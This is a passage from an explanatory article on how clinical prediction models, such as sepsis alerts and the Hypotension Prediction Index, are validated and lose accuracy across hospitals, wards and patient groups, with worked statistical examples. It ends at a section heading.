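The stable result before cultures and antibiotics offers limited reassurance because the study's Sepsis-3 definition timed sepsis from the culture or antibiotics, so the main analysis had already left out most of a septic patient's later scores. SEP-1 offers a better test because its timing does not depend on either action. Under SEP-1, the AUROC fell only slightly, which suggests that the second model relies much less on doctors' suspicions than the first.

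The lactate result is harder to interpret. Lactate is a strict cut-off, since it was the first of the four orders in 47% of cases at Michigan. But the Boston researchers also reported that the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the PPV across all levels of sensitivity, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. If the model had only ranked the same patients less well, this figure would normally have fallen. The most likely explanation is that sepsis was more common among the patients who remained in the analysis, perhaps because most of them were ill enough to need a lactate test. Such patients are harder to tell apart, whatever data the model uses. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, a cut-off that included lactate orders barely lowered the AUROC.

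### When clinicians' concern is a useful signal

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes using a doctor's order as an input from data leakage, in which a model uses information that did not yet exist at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. A lactate order placed at 11:30 is already in the record when the model makes a prediction at noon. The order may also carry information that is available nowhere else, because experienced staff notice changes that no field in the record captures. The paper cites research on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only administrative data and the activity of the care team came close to the published results of models that used the full record.

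When an alert reflects a clinician's existing concern, its value depends on who receives it. A doctor who has just ordered a lactate test learns little from an alert triggered by that order, but a rapid response nurse who covers several wards may learn from it that a colleague is worried. The CONCERN system deliberately uses such signs of concern, estimating risk from patterns in nurses' charting.

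This is a good argument for including staff actions in a model, but it does not justify claiming that the model recognises illness before staff do. Yang and colleagues propose that developers state in advance at which stage of care they expect the model to help, then test it with only the information available at that stage. For a model that should work before anyone suspects a problem, the researchers would choose an observable sign of suspicion, discard any scores produced after it, and repeat the test with other plausible signs. Removing orders from the inputs isn't enough, because a worried nurse may also measure a patient's blood pressure more often. On the other hand, some hospitals order tests by protocol, so an order does not always mean that anyone was worried.

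### How the Hypotension Prediction Index left out the hard cases

An AUROC also depends on which patients the test includes. About two-thirds of the Boston encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Easy cases belong in the test if the hospital will use the model on them. A study that leaves out hard cases has a more serious problem, because the hospital will still use the model on those patients.

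The best-known example is the Hypotension Prediction Index, a proprietary model from the device maker Edwards Lifesciences that warns staff in operating rooms and intensive care of low blood pressure. The software analyses the shape of the arterial pressure wave and produces a number from 0 to 100. A high number means that the patient's mean arterial pressure is likely to fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. In the developers' 2018 external validation, the model had an AUROC of 0.95 for predictions five minutes ahead.

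*Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022) traces the index's reported performance to how its developers chose their data. For each episode of low pressure, they took a reading from 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier, whatever the pressure was then. For comparison, they took the midpoint of a 30-minute period in which the pressure never fell to 75 or below. Any reading below 75 in the data therefore came before an episode of low pressure. In real patients, pressure often dips to 70 and recovers by itself.

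For example, suppose a model simply flags every moment when the patient's current blood pressure is below 75. In this hypothetical data, it flags 60 of the 100 moments that precede low pressure and 180 of the 900 that do not.

| | All moments | Without uneventful moments below 75 |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 60 | 60 |
| False flags | 180 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity | 80% | 100% |
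| PPV | 25% | 100% |

The rule is the same in both columns, but it looks infallible in the second. The developers' published curve similarly showed a specificity of about 100% at a sensitivity of more than 60%. *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, an editorial on the criticism, calls such accuracy unlikely because blood loss and the surgeon's actions can also lower blood pressure.

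The developers trained the model on data chosen in the same way, so the problem may affect the model as well as the test. In those data, the current pressure predicted the outcome perfectly below 75, so the other features of the pressure wave could add nothing. Enevoldsen and Vistisen therefore suspected that the index was little more than the current pressure on a different scale. They presented this as a hypothesis because they had no access to the algorithm and supported their argument with a simulation.

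They also found that most later validations seemed to share the bias. Three selected their data the same way, and three more published similarly shaped curves without explaining how they chose the uneventful moments. One study avoided the problem by taking readings from before both kinds of event. It reported an AUROC of 0.77 but included only 77 episodes of low blood pressure.

### Would an ordinary pressure alarm do as well?

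The maker replied in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (Davies, Sessler and colleagues, 2024). Five of its 14 authors were Edwards employees. The team reanalysed data from 2,022 patients, first with the original method and then with one that included every usable reading outside an episode of low blood pressure, even those between 65 and 75. For predictions five minutes ahead, the AUROC fell only from 0.957 to 0.923. The team concluded that the index still predicts low pressure well.

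That is a fair answer to the criticism that the original AUROC was badly inflated, but it doesn't show that the index is worth having. In the new analysis, the current pressure alone had an AUROC of 0.932, slightly higher than the index's, and it also did slightly better at 10 and 15 minutes.

Two Dutch teams compared the alerts themselves. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues studied 100 surgical patients in *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension* (2024). An alarm set at a mean pressure of 73 agreed with the index's standard alert 97% of the time. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues analysed 91 patients in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (2025) and distinguished two kinds of alert. The monitor sounds as soon as the index reaches 85, but shows a pop-up message only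 if the index stays there for 40 seconds.

| | Index | Current pressure |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, 5 minutes ahead (Davies and colleagues) | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| AUROC, within 5 minutes (Mulder and colleagues) | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| PPV, alarm at 72 (Mulder and colleagues) | 31.9% | 32.9% |
| PPV, immediate alert, alarm at 72 (Rellum and colleagues) | 30.6% | 27.3% |
| PPV, after 40 seconds, alarm at 72 (Rellum and colleagues) | 55.6% | 50.2% |

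The pop-up message was right about twice as often as an ordinary pressure alarm, but most of that advantage came from its 40-second delay. The pressure alarm improved almost as much when the researchers gave it the same delay. A fair comparison has to use the same alert rule for both. Rellum and colleagues point out that monitors do not currently offer a delayed pressure alarm, so the pop-up may still be the better choice in practice. On average, the pop-up came 2.6 minutes before the pressure fell too low.

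Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, want the index revalidated or rebuilt, and note that an erratum has retracted the main conclusion of one published validation. But Edwards' undated product page, *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software*, still describes the index as a better predictor than mean arterial pressure, citing an earlier analysis from two hospitals.

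Predicting low blood pressure is difficult for other models too. Zhao (2026), in *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, tested a different model on surgical recordings from a hospital in Seoul, using consecutive decision times instead of selected moments. An episode counted only if the pressure had been normal for the previous five minutes, and each alert could count for only one episode. With a limit on false alerts, the model predicted 16% of episodes, and about 14% of its alerts were correct. These rules are stricter than those in the Dutch studies, so the figures do not show that the model is worse than the index.

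### What trials of the index can and cannot show

*Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* pooled 11 randomised trials. Patients had fewer and shorter episodes of low blood pressure when staff used the index, but rates of kidney injury, one of the complications doctors hope to prevent, did not differ significantly. *Year in Review 2025* describes a pilot trial of 150 patients having lung surgery, where the index also reduced low blood pressure. Kidney injury occurred in 5 of 75 patients in one group and 3 of 71 in the other, far too few cases to determine whether the index protects the kidneys.

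Low blood pressure may become less common in a trial even if the predictions are poor, because staff who receive an alert also pay more attention to blood pressure, and in many trials they followed a treatment plan that the comparison group did not have. A German trial, *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*, partly addressed this by giving one group a treatment plan without the index. To find out whether the waveform analysis adds anything, a trial would also need a group with the same plan and a simple alarm that sounds when blood pressure falls to 72 or 73 mmHg.

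Acting on false alerts could also do harm. *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring* found that aortic surgery patients spent more time with high blood pressure when staff used the index, possibly because of overtreatment. The study was retrospective, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The 11 pooled trials showed no significant difference in high blood pressure.

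### What a sound validation reports

TRIPOD+AI is a 2024 guideline on what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model, whether it uses traditional statistics or machine learning. Its checklist covers how they selected patients, how and when they determined the outcome, what data the model used, how they handled missing values and how they measured performance. This reporting makes a flattering choice easier to spot but doesn't prevent one, and errors can still get through. The Boston study followed TRIPOD+AI, yet it reports 519 deaths among 5,832 encounters with Sepsis-3 as 14.2%, which doesn't match. The count is probably wrong, because the study also gives 519 deaths for SEP-1, where that number fits the stated percentage.

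A sound report on an early-warning system states the exact point from which it measures time and gives results for at least one other reasonable definition of the event. It gives the model's accuracy before staff first acted and explains how long the researchers followed patients who did not have the event. It counts the patients and moments they excluded and shows whether including them changes the results. It also compares the model with the simplest available alternative, on the same patients and with the same alert rule.

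Performance should include calibration and usefulness as well as the AUROC. A score of 60 from the Boston model did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, and the PPV never exceeded 50% at any threshold. The researchers also calculated net benefit, which weighs the cases a model finds against its false alerts:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{true flags}}{N} - \frac{\text{false flags}}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

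At a threshold score of 9, the Boston model flagged about 212 of every 1,000 encounters, of which 24 involved sepsis and 188 did not. Net benefit is the number of true flags minus the number of false ones, with false flags weighted according to the lowest risk of sepsis at which staff would consider a patient worth checking. If that risk is 5%, each false flag counts 1/19 as much as a true one, and the net benefit is about 14 per 1,000 encounters, equivalent to finding 14 cases with no false alerts. If it is 20%, each false flag counts a quarter as much, and the net benefit is about −23. At this threshold score, the hospital would be better off without the alerts unless its staff were willing to check about eight patients without sepsis for each one who had it.

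## Why does a model lose accuracy at another hospital?

A model reflects the patients, staff habits and record-keeping of the hospitals that supplied its data. Another hospital may differ in any of these. Researchers call such a difference dataset shift, and it can make a model less accurate even if the original validation was sound. Across published external tests of intensive care models, AUROC falls by only about 0.04 on average, but by more than 0.05 in nearly four out of ten studies.

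### How hospitals differ

One difference between hospitals is the patients they treat. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) compared four large collections of intensive care records. Three come from hospitals in Amsterdam, Bern and Boston, and the fourth, eICU, covers 208 hospitals across the United States. In Amsterdam 72% of admissions were surgical, while in eICU 79% were medical. Do and colleagues report that 43% of intensive care patients in Berlin received vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, compared with 13% in the Boston records. A normal blood pressure is much less reassuring when a patient needs a strong drug to reach it, and a model that uses blood pressure but ignores the drug will not account for this difference.

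Event rates differ too. Among patients who had spent a day in intensive care, the share who died there was 5.5% in eICU and 15.8% in Amsterdam. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* cites international studies in which 26% of patients with septic shock in Australia died, compared with more than 40% in Europe.

Some of the variation in event rates comes from researchers' choices. Moor, Bennet and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Sepsis in Multi-Site, Multi-National Intensive Care Cohorts Using Deep Learning*, found sepsis in 17.1% of stays, whereas Rockenschaub and colleagues found it in 5.2%, using largely the same databases. One reason is that Moor's team excluded any eICU hospital where fewer than 15% of patients met the definition, because missing records had probably hidden some cases there.

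Hospitals also differ in when they order tests. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only when they are worried about a patient. They test 50 of 1,000 patients, and 25 of the 50 have sepsis. A second hospital tests everyone with a fever, which is 300 of 1,000 patients, and 30 of the 300 have sepsis. Simply being tested therefore means a 50% risk of sepsis at the first hospital but a 10% risk at the second. A model built at the first hospital would overestimate the risk for hundreds of patients at the second.

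Developers often deliberately tell a model which measurements are missing. Do and colleagues tested a model that received, along with each measurement, a yes-or-no flag for whether the value was missing. Such flags can reveal what staff were thinking, but they may also make the model depend on one hospital's routines. Results from earlier studies conflict on whether the flags make sepsis models lose more accuracy at other hospitals.

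Finally, hospitals differ in their devices, units and record fields. American laboratories usually report creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, in milligrams per decilitre, while many European ones use micromoles per litre. A healthy value of 1.0 in the first unit is about 88 in the second, which a model built for the first unit would treat as severe kidney failure. To prevent such errors, Moor and colleagues converted units, deleted values that an intensive care doctor considered impossible, and compared the spread of each measurement across the databases. These checks could still miss a small device error, such as a thermometer that reads a third of a degree low.

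A database may also lack a field needed to define sepsis. The usual definition of suspected infection requires both a culture and antibiotics, but the Bern database has no records of cultures and eICU has few, so Moor's team used repeated doses of antibiotics instead. In the Boston records, which allow both rules, 69% of the patients who met either rule met both. In Amsterdam only 42% did, because surgeons often give antibiotics to prevent infection. A model may therefore seem to fail at a new hospital partly because "sepsis" covers different patients there.

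### When only the event rate changes

A change in the event rate can make a model's predictions less accurate without changing its AUROC. In this invented example, a model sorts patients into three bands. Its developers built it at hospital A, where 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. At hospital B, only 20 of 1,000 patients have it, but patients with sepsis look the same at both hospitals, and so do patients without it.

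| Band | Predicted risk | A: sepsis | A: no sepsis | B: sepsis | B: no sepsis | True risk at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 60 | 90 | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| Medium | 10% | 30 | 270 | 6 | 294 | 2% |
| Low | 1.8% | 10 | 540 | 2 | 588 | 0.3% |

The AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.825 at both hospitals because it compares patients who have sepsis with patients who do not, and the scores within each group are distributed the same way at both. If staff receive an alert for everyone in the high band, the sensitivity stays at 60% and the specificity at 90%, but the PPV falls from 40% to 11% at hospital B. The model is also poorly calibrated there, as its predicted risks add up to about 85 cases of sepsis and only 20 occur.

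If nothing else differs, the hospital can correct the risks with a single multiplication. The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk, and p is the event rate at each hospital:

$$\text{odds}_B = \text{odds}_A \times \frac{p_B/(1-p_B)}{p_A/(1-p_A)}$$

For the high band, the odds fall from 0.667 to 0.122, which is a risk of 11%. The predicted risk is now accurate, but the alerts are no better, because a nurse at hospital B still has to check nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

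### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Sepsis Watch, a real model, showed a similar split between ranking and alerts. It is a neural network that Duke built from its own records of October 2014 to December 2015 and has used since 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran it on records of 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Two of the departments belong to hospitals and two, Green and Wadsworth, stand alone. Of the visits, 3.4% involved sepsis within 36 hours.

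The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* reports the effect of each department setting its own alert threshold. An alert counted as correct if the patient met the criteria for sepsis within 12 hours, and each alert suppressed further alerts for eight hours.

| Department | AUROC | PPV at 60% sensitivity | Sensitivity at 20% PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 0.919 | 23.9% | 76.2% |
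| Barberton | 0.906 | 23.1% | 70.9% |
| Green | 0.960 | 16.3% | 27.0% |
| Wadsworth | 0.928 | 20.1% | 61.2% |

Green had the highest AUROC but the least useful alerts. If its staff required one in five alerts to be correct, the model would find only about a quarter of their sepsis cases. Sepsis was probably rarer at Green than at the hospital departments, which would make a larger share of its alerts false even with a high AUROC.

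Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a sepsis model can stay accurate at another hospital. The patients lived in another state and were treated at least four years after those in the training data. Accuracy was also similar for Black and White patients, which Valan and colleagues attribute to the mix of patients at Duke, 30% of whom were Black.

Some of the success may be specific to the test. The definition of sepsis required an order for a blood culture, and the model's inputs included medicines, so its high score could partly reflect doctors' existing suspicions of sepsis. The researchers, who included the model's developers, left out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival. It is unclear how the Ohio results compare with Duke's, because the preprint gives three different AUROCs for Duke (0.88, 0.94 and 0.83). The 0.83 figure would mean that the model did better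 in Ohio than at Duke, which could easily happen if Ohio's emergency departments saw more patients who were plainly not septic.

### Tests across intensive care units

Intensive care is a harder test because nearly everyone there is ill, but early results were encouraging. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, found that one model trained across many eICU hospitals performed well at others, even compared with a model refitted on the new hospital's own records.

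A year later, PhysioNet, the archive behind the 2015 competition on false rhythm alarms, ran one on sepsis, which Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020) describe in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*. The organisers gave competitors the records of 40,336 patients from two American hospital systems. They kept back the records of another 24,819 patients from those two systems and a third, which they did not name. For every hour of a stay, each algorithm had to predict whether sepsis was coming. A warning six hours ahead earned the most credit, while late, missed and false warnings lost points. A perfect algorithm would score 1, and one that never gave a warning would score 0.

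The organisers scored entries from 88 teams. The algorithms generally did much better at the two familiar systems than at the third, and those that ranked highest at the first two tended to rank relatively low at the third. Reyna and colleagues say that algorithms did particularly badly if they had picked up patterns in how one hospital collects data. Most measurements had similar distributions in all three systems, so a hospital could compare its patients' typical heart rates and blood tests with those in the training data, find them similar, and still get poor predictions.

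The AUROC was also a poor guide to the competition score at the third system, where the correlation between them was 0.05. At the two familiar systems, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.84. This is probably because the competition score, unlike the AUROC, depended on each team's threshold, which the team had chosen using the two familiar systems.

Moor and colleagues tested sepsis models across countries. They built the models on databases from the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and left out antibiotics, fluids and vasopressors so that the models could not rely on treatment doctors had already started. Within the same database, the average AUROC was 0.85. For each new database, the team used the highest of the scores from the models trained on the other databases, and the average AUROC fell to 0.76. When they set the threshold to catch 80% of the sepsis cases, the PPV dropped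 from 39% to 29% and the median lead time from 3.7 hours to less than two.

Differences in event rates cannot explain that loss, because the researchers had adjusted every test set to a sepsis rate of 17%. A model might do even worse in a real hospital, because the researchers chose each threshold using the outcomes in the test data, which a hospital does not have when it first switches a model on.

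When Do and colleagues tested a Boston model in Berlin, its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. The same kind of model had lost only 0.07 to 0.10 on the Bern, Amsterdam and eICU records, although the evaluation method was somewhat different. With the threshold set to catch 80% of sepsis cases in each place, alerts for patients without sepsis rose from 0.25 an hour in Boston to more than twice that in Berlin.

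As a check, the Berlin researchers also used the model to predict sepsis up to 100 hours ahead, further than anyone could reasonably expect to foresee it. Its accuracy fell towards chance in Berlin, as it should, but stayed well above chance in Boston. The researchers suggest that the model may have fitted general signs of poor health, or patterns specific to the Boston hospital. The model clearly outperformed plain logistic regression in Boston, but its advantage shrank in Berlin and disappeared in some comparisons.

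### Training on several hospitals' records

Training a model on data from several hospitals may keep it from fitting one hospital's habits too closely, because a link between a measurement and sepsis that holds in three countries is less likely to be specific to one hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues tested this by training models on three of their four databases and evaluating them on the one left out. The models predicted death once, after a day in intensive care, and kidney injury and sepsis every hour, up to six hours ahead.

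| Event and test database | AUROC, trained there | AUROC, trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Death, Bern | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Death, Boston | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| Kidney injury, Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.856 |
| Kidney injury, Bern | 0.826 | 0.683 |
| Sepsis, eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 |
| Sepsis, Boston | 0.816 | 0.787 |

In four of these six comparisons, the pooled model came within about 0.03 of one trained on the new hospital's own records. A model trained on a single database could lose far more when moved to another, as when a kidney injury model trained on Amsterdam data lost 0.21 on eICU. The pooled models were roughly as good as the best of the three single-database models. Since a hospital can't know in advance which of those three would work best for it, pooling is the safer choice. But pooling failed badly for kidney injury in Bern, and the pooled models often overestimated risks.

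The table also shows why researchers should train a local model for comparison when they have enough data. A sepsis model trained on eICU data had an AUROC of about 0.75 on that data and 0.77 in Boston, but a model trained in Boston reached about 0.82 there. Comparing the eICU model's two scores would not have shown this gap.

The team also tried five training methods designed to favour relationships that hold at every hospital, but none consistently beat ordinary pooled training. One raised the AUROC for kidney injury from 0.683 to 0.754 in Bern but lowered it from 0.804 to 0.656 in eICU. Variety in the records may matter more than the training method. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that almost any American hospital will resemble one of the 208 in eICU, which would explain why Johnson and colleagues saw such good transfer in 2018.

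Some developers take pooling further by pretraining a large intensive care model on records from many units without targeting any one event. For example, they may train it to predict the next measurements, then adapt it to sepsis or kidney injury with fewer labelled cases. This should help most where local cases are scarce, but it makes testing harder. Rockenschaub and colleagues could find only four large open databases of intensive care records, all from Western countries. If a model is pretrained on all four, no other large public database is left to test it on, so its developers need a hospital willing to test it on private records.

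### Recalibration and local retraining

Recalibration changes how a model's scores translate into risks without changing the model itself. The usual method, isotonic regression, estimates the risk for each score from how often patients with that score went on to have the event, and never assigns a lower risk to a higher score. Because it essentially keeps patients in the same order, it cannot fix a poor ranking of patients by risk. After Do and colleagues recalibrated their model on Berlin patients, the predicted risks matched events reasonably well, but the ranking was as poor as before.

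Local retraining can improve the model's ranking of patients because it changes the weight given to each measurement. When Moor's team retrained their models on a tenth of the new site's records, the average AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.81, still below the 0.85 the models had reached at their original sites.

The best way to use local records depends on how many there are. *Evaluating Deep Learning Sepsis Prediction Models in ICUs Under Distribution Shift* (2025) compared several approaches on 216,536 stays from Bern, Boston and eICU. Fine-tuning, the most common way to adjust an existing model, did worse than the main alternatives at every amount of local data. With fewer than 8,000 local stays or more than 32,000, fuller retraining and training on both sites' merged records were the better choices. Between those amounts, domain adaptation, which penalises a model for representing the two hospitals'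 patients differently, worked best.

The better methods differed very little, however. With a medium amount of local data, domain adaptation had an AUROC of 0.720, retraining 0.719 and merged training 0.712. On this evidence, a hospital should avoid routine fine-tuning but has little reason to prefer one of these three methods over another. All three AUROCs are also well below those of the best local models in Boston, so adaptation doesn't make sepsis in intensive care easy to predict.

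Retraining has its own risks. A model refitted on local records will learn local habits, including slow or mistaken ones, and nobody else will have tested the new model. Even after retraining, the four health systems in the Epic study needed very different thresholds.

### Models that decline to score unfamiliar patients

Recalibration and retraining adjust a model to a whole hospital. COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego, also checks each patient's record against two stored groups of past patients, one with sepsis and one without. If the record is too unlike both groups, the software labels the case indeterminate and gives no prediction.

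The check uses a technique called conformal prediction. The developer chooses a measure of how unusual a record is, such as its distance from the most similar stored records, and calculates it for each of the n patients in a reference group. A new patient then gets a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference patients at least as unusual}}{n + 1}$$

Suppose a reference group has 999 patients and only four of them are at least as unusual as the new one. The p-value, which also counts the new patient, is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the cut-off is 0.05, the patient does not fit that group. If the p-value for the other group is also below the cut-off, the software does not produce a score.

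With this cut-off, no more than about 5% of new patients will fail a reference group's test, as long as they come from the same population as that group. If the software rejects 30% of patients at a new hospital, the patients or their records must differ from the reference data. The hospital learns this within days, without waiting to see who develops sepsis. For instance, if a laboratory reports creatinine in the wrong unit, the software should reject many more patients.

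But the check examines only the inputs. In the invented example, every patient at hospital B looks just like patients at hospital A, so the software would accept them as readily as before, even though the PPV fell from 40% to 11%. The check would also miss a change in what a familiar reading means, such as when a lactate test stops being a sign of worry.

Declining to score a patient is also risky, because an unusual record may belong to someone very sick and staff could mistake a missing score for a low one. A developer who reports accuracy only for the patients the software scored has left out hard cases, much as the developers of the Hypotension Prediction Index did. A fair report includes the share of septic patients whom the software declined to score and counts them in the sensitivity figure.

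### Why one good test is not enough

A validation measures how a model performed on one group of patients, during one period, where staff measured and recorded data in a particular way. The result doesn't guarantee the same performance at another hospital, or even later at the same hospital, because its patients and practices change. By this argument, no model is permanently validated, and calling one "validated" means little without saying where and when it was tested.

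Past tests are still useful, because results from many varied hospitals narrow the range of performance to expect at the next one, especially if researchers choose difficult hospitals. Campagner and colleagues (2025) trained models on emergency patients and tested them on five other groups, picked because their event rates, patients or missing data differed from the training set. A model that does well in such a test deserves more trust than one that has done well at five similar hospitals. But the next hospital still has to choose a threshold, and a high AUROC does not determine what it should be, as Green's emergency department shows.

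This is hardest for small hospitals. Valan and colleagues point out that local fine-tuning takes extra expertise, staff and computing, and they advise a silent trial with frontline clinicians before a hospital chooses a threshold. Many small hospitals have nobody to run such a trial, and they also have too few cases to measure accuracy precisely. A hospital with 3,000 stays a year, 3% of them with sepsis, has 90 cases after a full year. If the model catches 60% of them, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Halving that margin would take about 370 cases, or four years of records, by which time the hospital may have changed its laboratory or its software. With 90 cases, the margin on an AUROC of 0.80 would be more than 0.05, which is larger than the average loss the hospital would be trying to detect.

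Retraining is even less practical. A unit that admits 500 intensive care patients a year would need 16 years to collect the 8,000 stays at which domain adaptation started to help. Similar hospitals could pool their records, but a model trained on them would reflect the group as a whole and might not fit any one hospital.

A small hospital can still catch the largest errors with little work by adding up the predicted risks and comparing the total with the number of cases. At the invented hospital B, the predicted risks added up to 85 cases, but only 20 occurred. Chance would rarely shift a count of 20 by more than nine, so a few months of records would be enough to show that the predicted risks were far too high.

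## Does a model work equally well on every ward?

A model can rank patients well in the emergency department and much less well in intensive care, even when the health system trained it on its own records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the silent trial of the second Epic model at Mass General Brigham, tested how well each score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Performance varied far less by type of hospital. The AUROC per stay was 0.88 at the academic hospitals, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the two smallest.

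### Accuracy by route of admission

The Boston researchers also calculated a per-stay AUROC for each route into the hospital.

| Route | Stays | With sepsis (Sepsis-3) | AUROC, Sepsis-3 | AUROC, SEP-1 | AUROC, Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit only | 135,163 | 0.3% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Admitted from emergency | 43,247 | 10.0% | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 10.2% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
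| Admitted after planned surgery | 9,704 | 2.2% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| **All stays** | **198,494** | **2.9%** | **0.89** | **0.94** | **0.85** |

All three groups of admitted patients had a lower AUROC than the health system as a whole, whichever definition of sepsis the researchers used. Surgical patients had the highest AUROC of the three groups under Sepsis-3 but the lowest under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, so a surgical department could not rely on the results for one definition alone.

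The overall AUROC is higher because it includes comparisons between patients in different groups, many of which are easy. In a hypothetical hospital, 10 of 910 emergency patients and 90 of 390 ward patients have sepsis. The model's AUROC is only 0.70 within each group, but ward patients are sicker and tend to score higher whether or not they have sepsis. Pairing every patient who has sepsis with every patient who does not gives 120,000 pairs.

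| Patient with sepsis | Patient without sepsis | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | Emergency | 81,000 | 97% |
| Ward | Ward | 27,000 | 70% |
| Emergency | Emergency | 9,000 | 70% |
| Emergency | Ward | 3,000 | 20% |
| **All** | **All** | **120,000** | **87%** |

The hospital could report an AUROC of 0.87 for a model that reaches only 0.70 on the ward or in the emergency department alone. Two-thirds of the pairs compare a ward patient with sepsis to an emergency patient without it, a comparison no nurse has to make. A rule that scored every ward patient 1 and every emergency patient 0 would have an AUROC of 0.825 without using any measurements.

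The Boston hospitals admitted about 94% of the patients with sepsis and 30% of those without. By the same calculation, predicting sepsis for every admitted patient and no one else would give an AUROC of about 0.82. The model did better, at 0.89, even though nobody knows for certain on arrival who will be admitted. Still, much of its AUROC probably comes from separating patients who would soon go home from those who would stay.

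The Boston researchers give a similar explanation for the weaker results in intensive care. Most patients there already have abnormal readings and a raised risk of sepsis, so their scores lie closer together. The AUROC also fell as urgency at triage rose, from 0.95 for less urgent emergency patients to 0.74 for those who needed immediate care. But the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.04 to 0.34 between the same groups, because sepsis was far more common among the most urgent patients. A lower AUROC on a ward full of very sick people therefore doesn't mean that a smaller share of the model's alerts will be right.

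### Sepsis that begins in hospital

Doctors usually call an infection hospital-acquired if it begins at least 48 hours after admission, and community-acquired if the patient arrived with it. Someone who arrives with sepsis stands out among people with sprained wrists and stomach aches. A patient who develops it on the fourth day after bowel surgery may already have had a fast pulse from pain, a fever from the operation and antibiotics to prevent infection. Many patients in neighbouring beds also have the usual signs of sepsis.

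That is a plausible reason for the second Epic model to do worse on sepsis that starts in hospital, as Wong and colleagues suspected, but the Boston results by admission route don't establish it. Under Sepsis-3, sepsis began a median of 2.9 hours after arrival in patients admitted from the emergency department and 35 hours in those admitted directly. If late sepsis were simply harder to predict, the AUROC should have been lower for direct admissions, but it was higher, at 0.80 against 0.75.

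The comparison is a poor test, though. A quarter of the cases among direct admissions began within four hours, and fewer than half began after 48 hours. A patient who becomes septic late has also been scored more times, and so has had more chances of a high score, which helps the model in a per-stay evaluation. A better test would divide the cases by when they began and compare each with patients who had been on the same kind of ward for just as long.

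### Worn sensors on general wards

Continuous monitoring developed in intensive care, where patients mostly lie still and each nurse looks after one or two of them. Patients on a general ward walk to the bathroom, roll onto the sensor in their sleep and move out of wireless range. The sensor is usually a patch on the chest or a unit on the wrist. *From perception to response* (Dong and Yang, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of such devices outside intensive care. In one comparison of four systems, 6% to 38% of the data went missing, depending on the device.

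Breathing rate, an important early sign of decline, is also among the hardest to measure. In another of the studies, interference spoiled 9% of the temperature readings, 19% of the heart rates and 51% of the breathing rates.

The system in that study sounded an alarm only after a reading had stayed outside its limits for at least 14 minutes. It still produced 972 alarms, of which 878 were for technical or system faults. Two reviewers examined the other 94 and judged 33 true and 41 false, and could not decide about 20. Only about 3% of all the alarms were confirmed warnings about a patient. The median was 4.5 alarms per patient-day, so a nurse with eight such patients might receive 18 in a 12-hour shift, with fewer than one of them a confirmed warning. That is far fewer alarms than the 187 audible alarms per bed per day in San Francisco's intensive care units, so the problem on the ward is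 the small share of alarms worth answering.

A more elaborate algorithm does not necessarily help. Dong and Yang describe one that was tested on recorded data and would have sent about one alert per patient-day. Staff would have had to evaluate 152 alerts to find one that was correct.

Some patients cannot or will not wear the sensors. In one trial, 34 of 142 patients stopped early, and in another study the device came off 21% of patients, some because they were delirious. New confusion can be a sign of sepsis, so some of the patients who go unmonitored are among those who most need monitoring.

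Responses to alerts can also be slow or missing. *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (Subaharan, Venkatesan et al., 2026) cites research on surgical wards in which the median time to acknowledge an alert was more than 100 minutes. A nurse may go to the bedside long before acknowledging the alert on the phone, so the real delay could be much shorter. Some hospitals have dropped the alarms and ask nurses to review each patient's trends twice a shift. In one study of this approach, nurses documented the review in 80.5% of shifts. A later study found that staff followed the procedure about 71% of the time, and that the rate fell over the months on the medical ward.

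### The Danish WARD project

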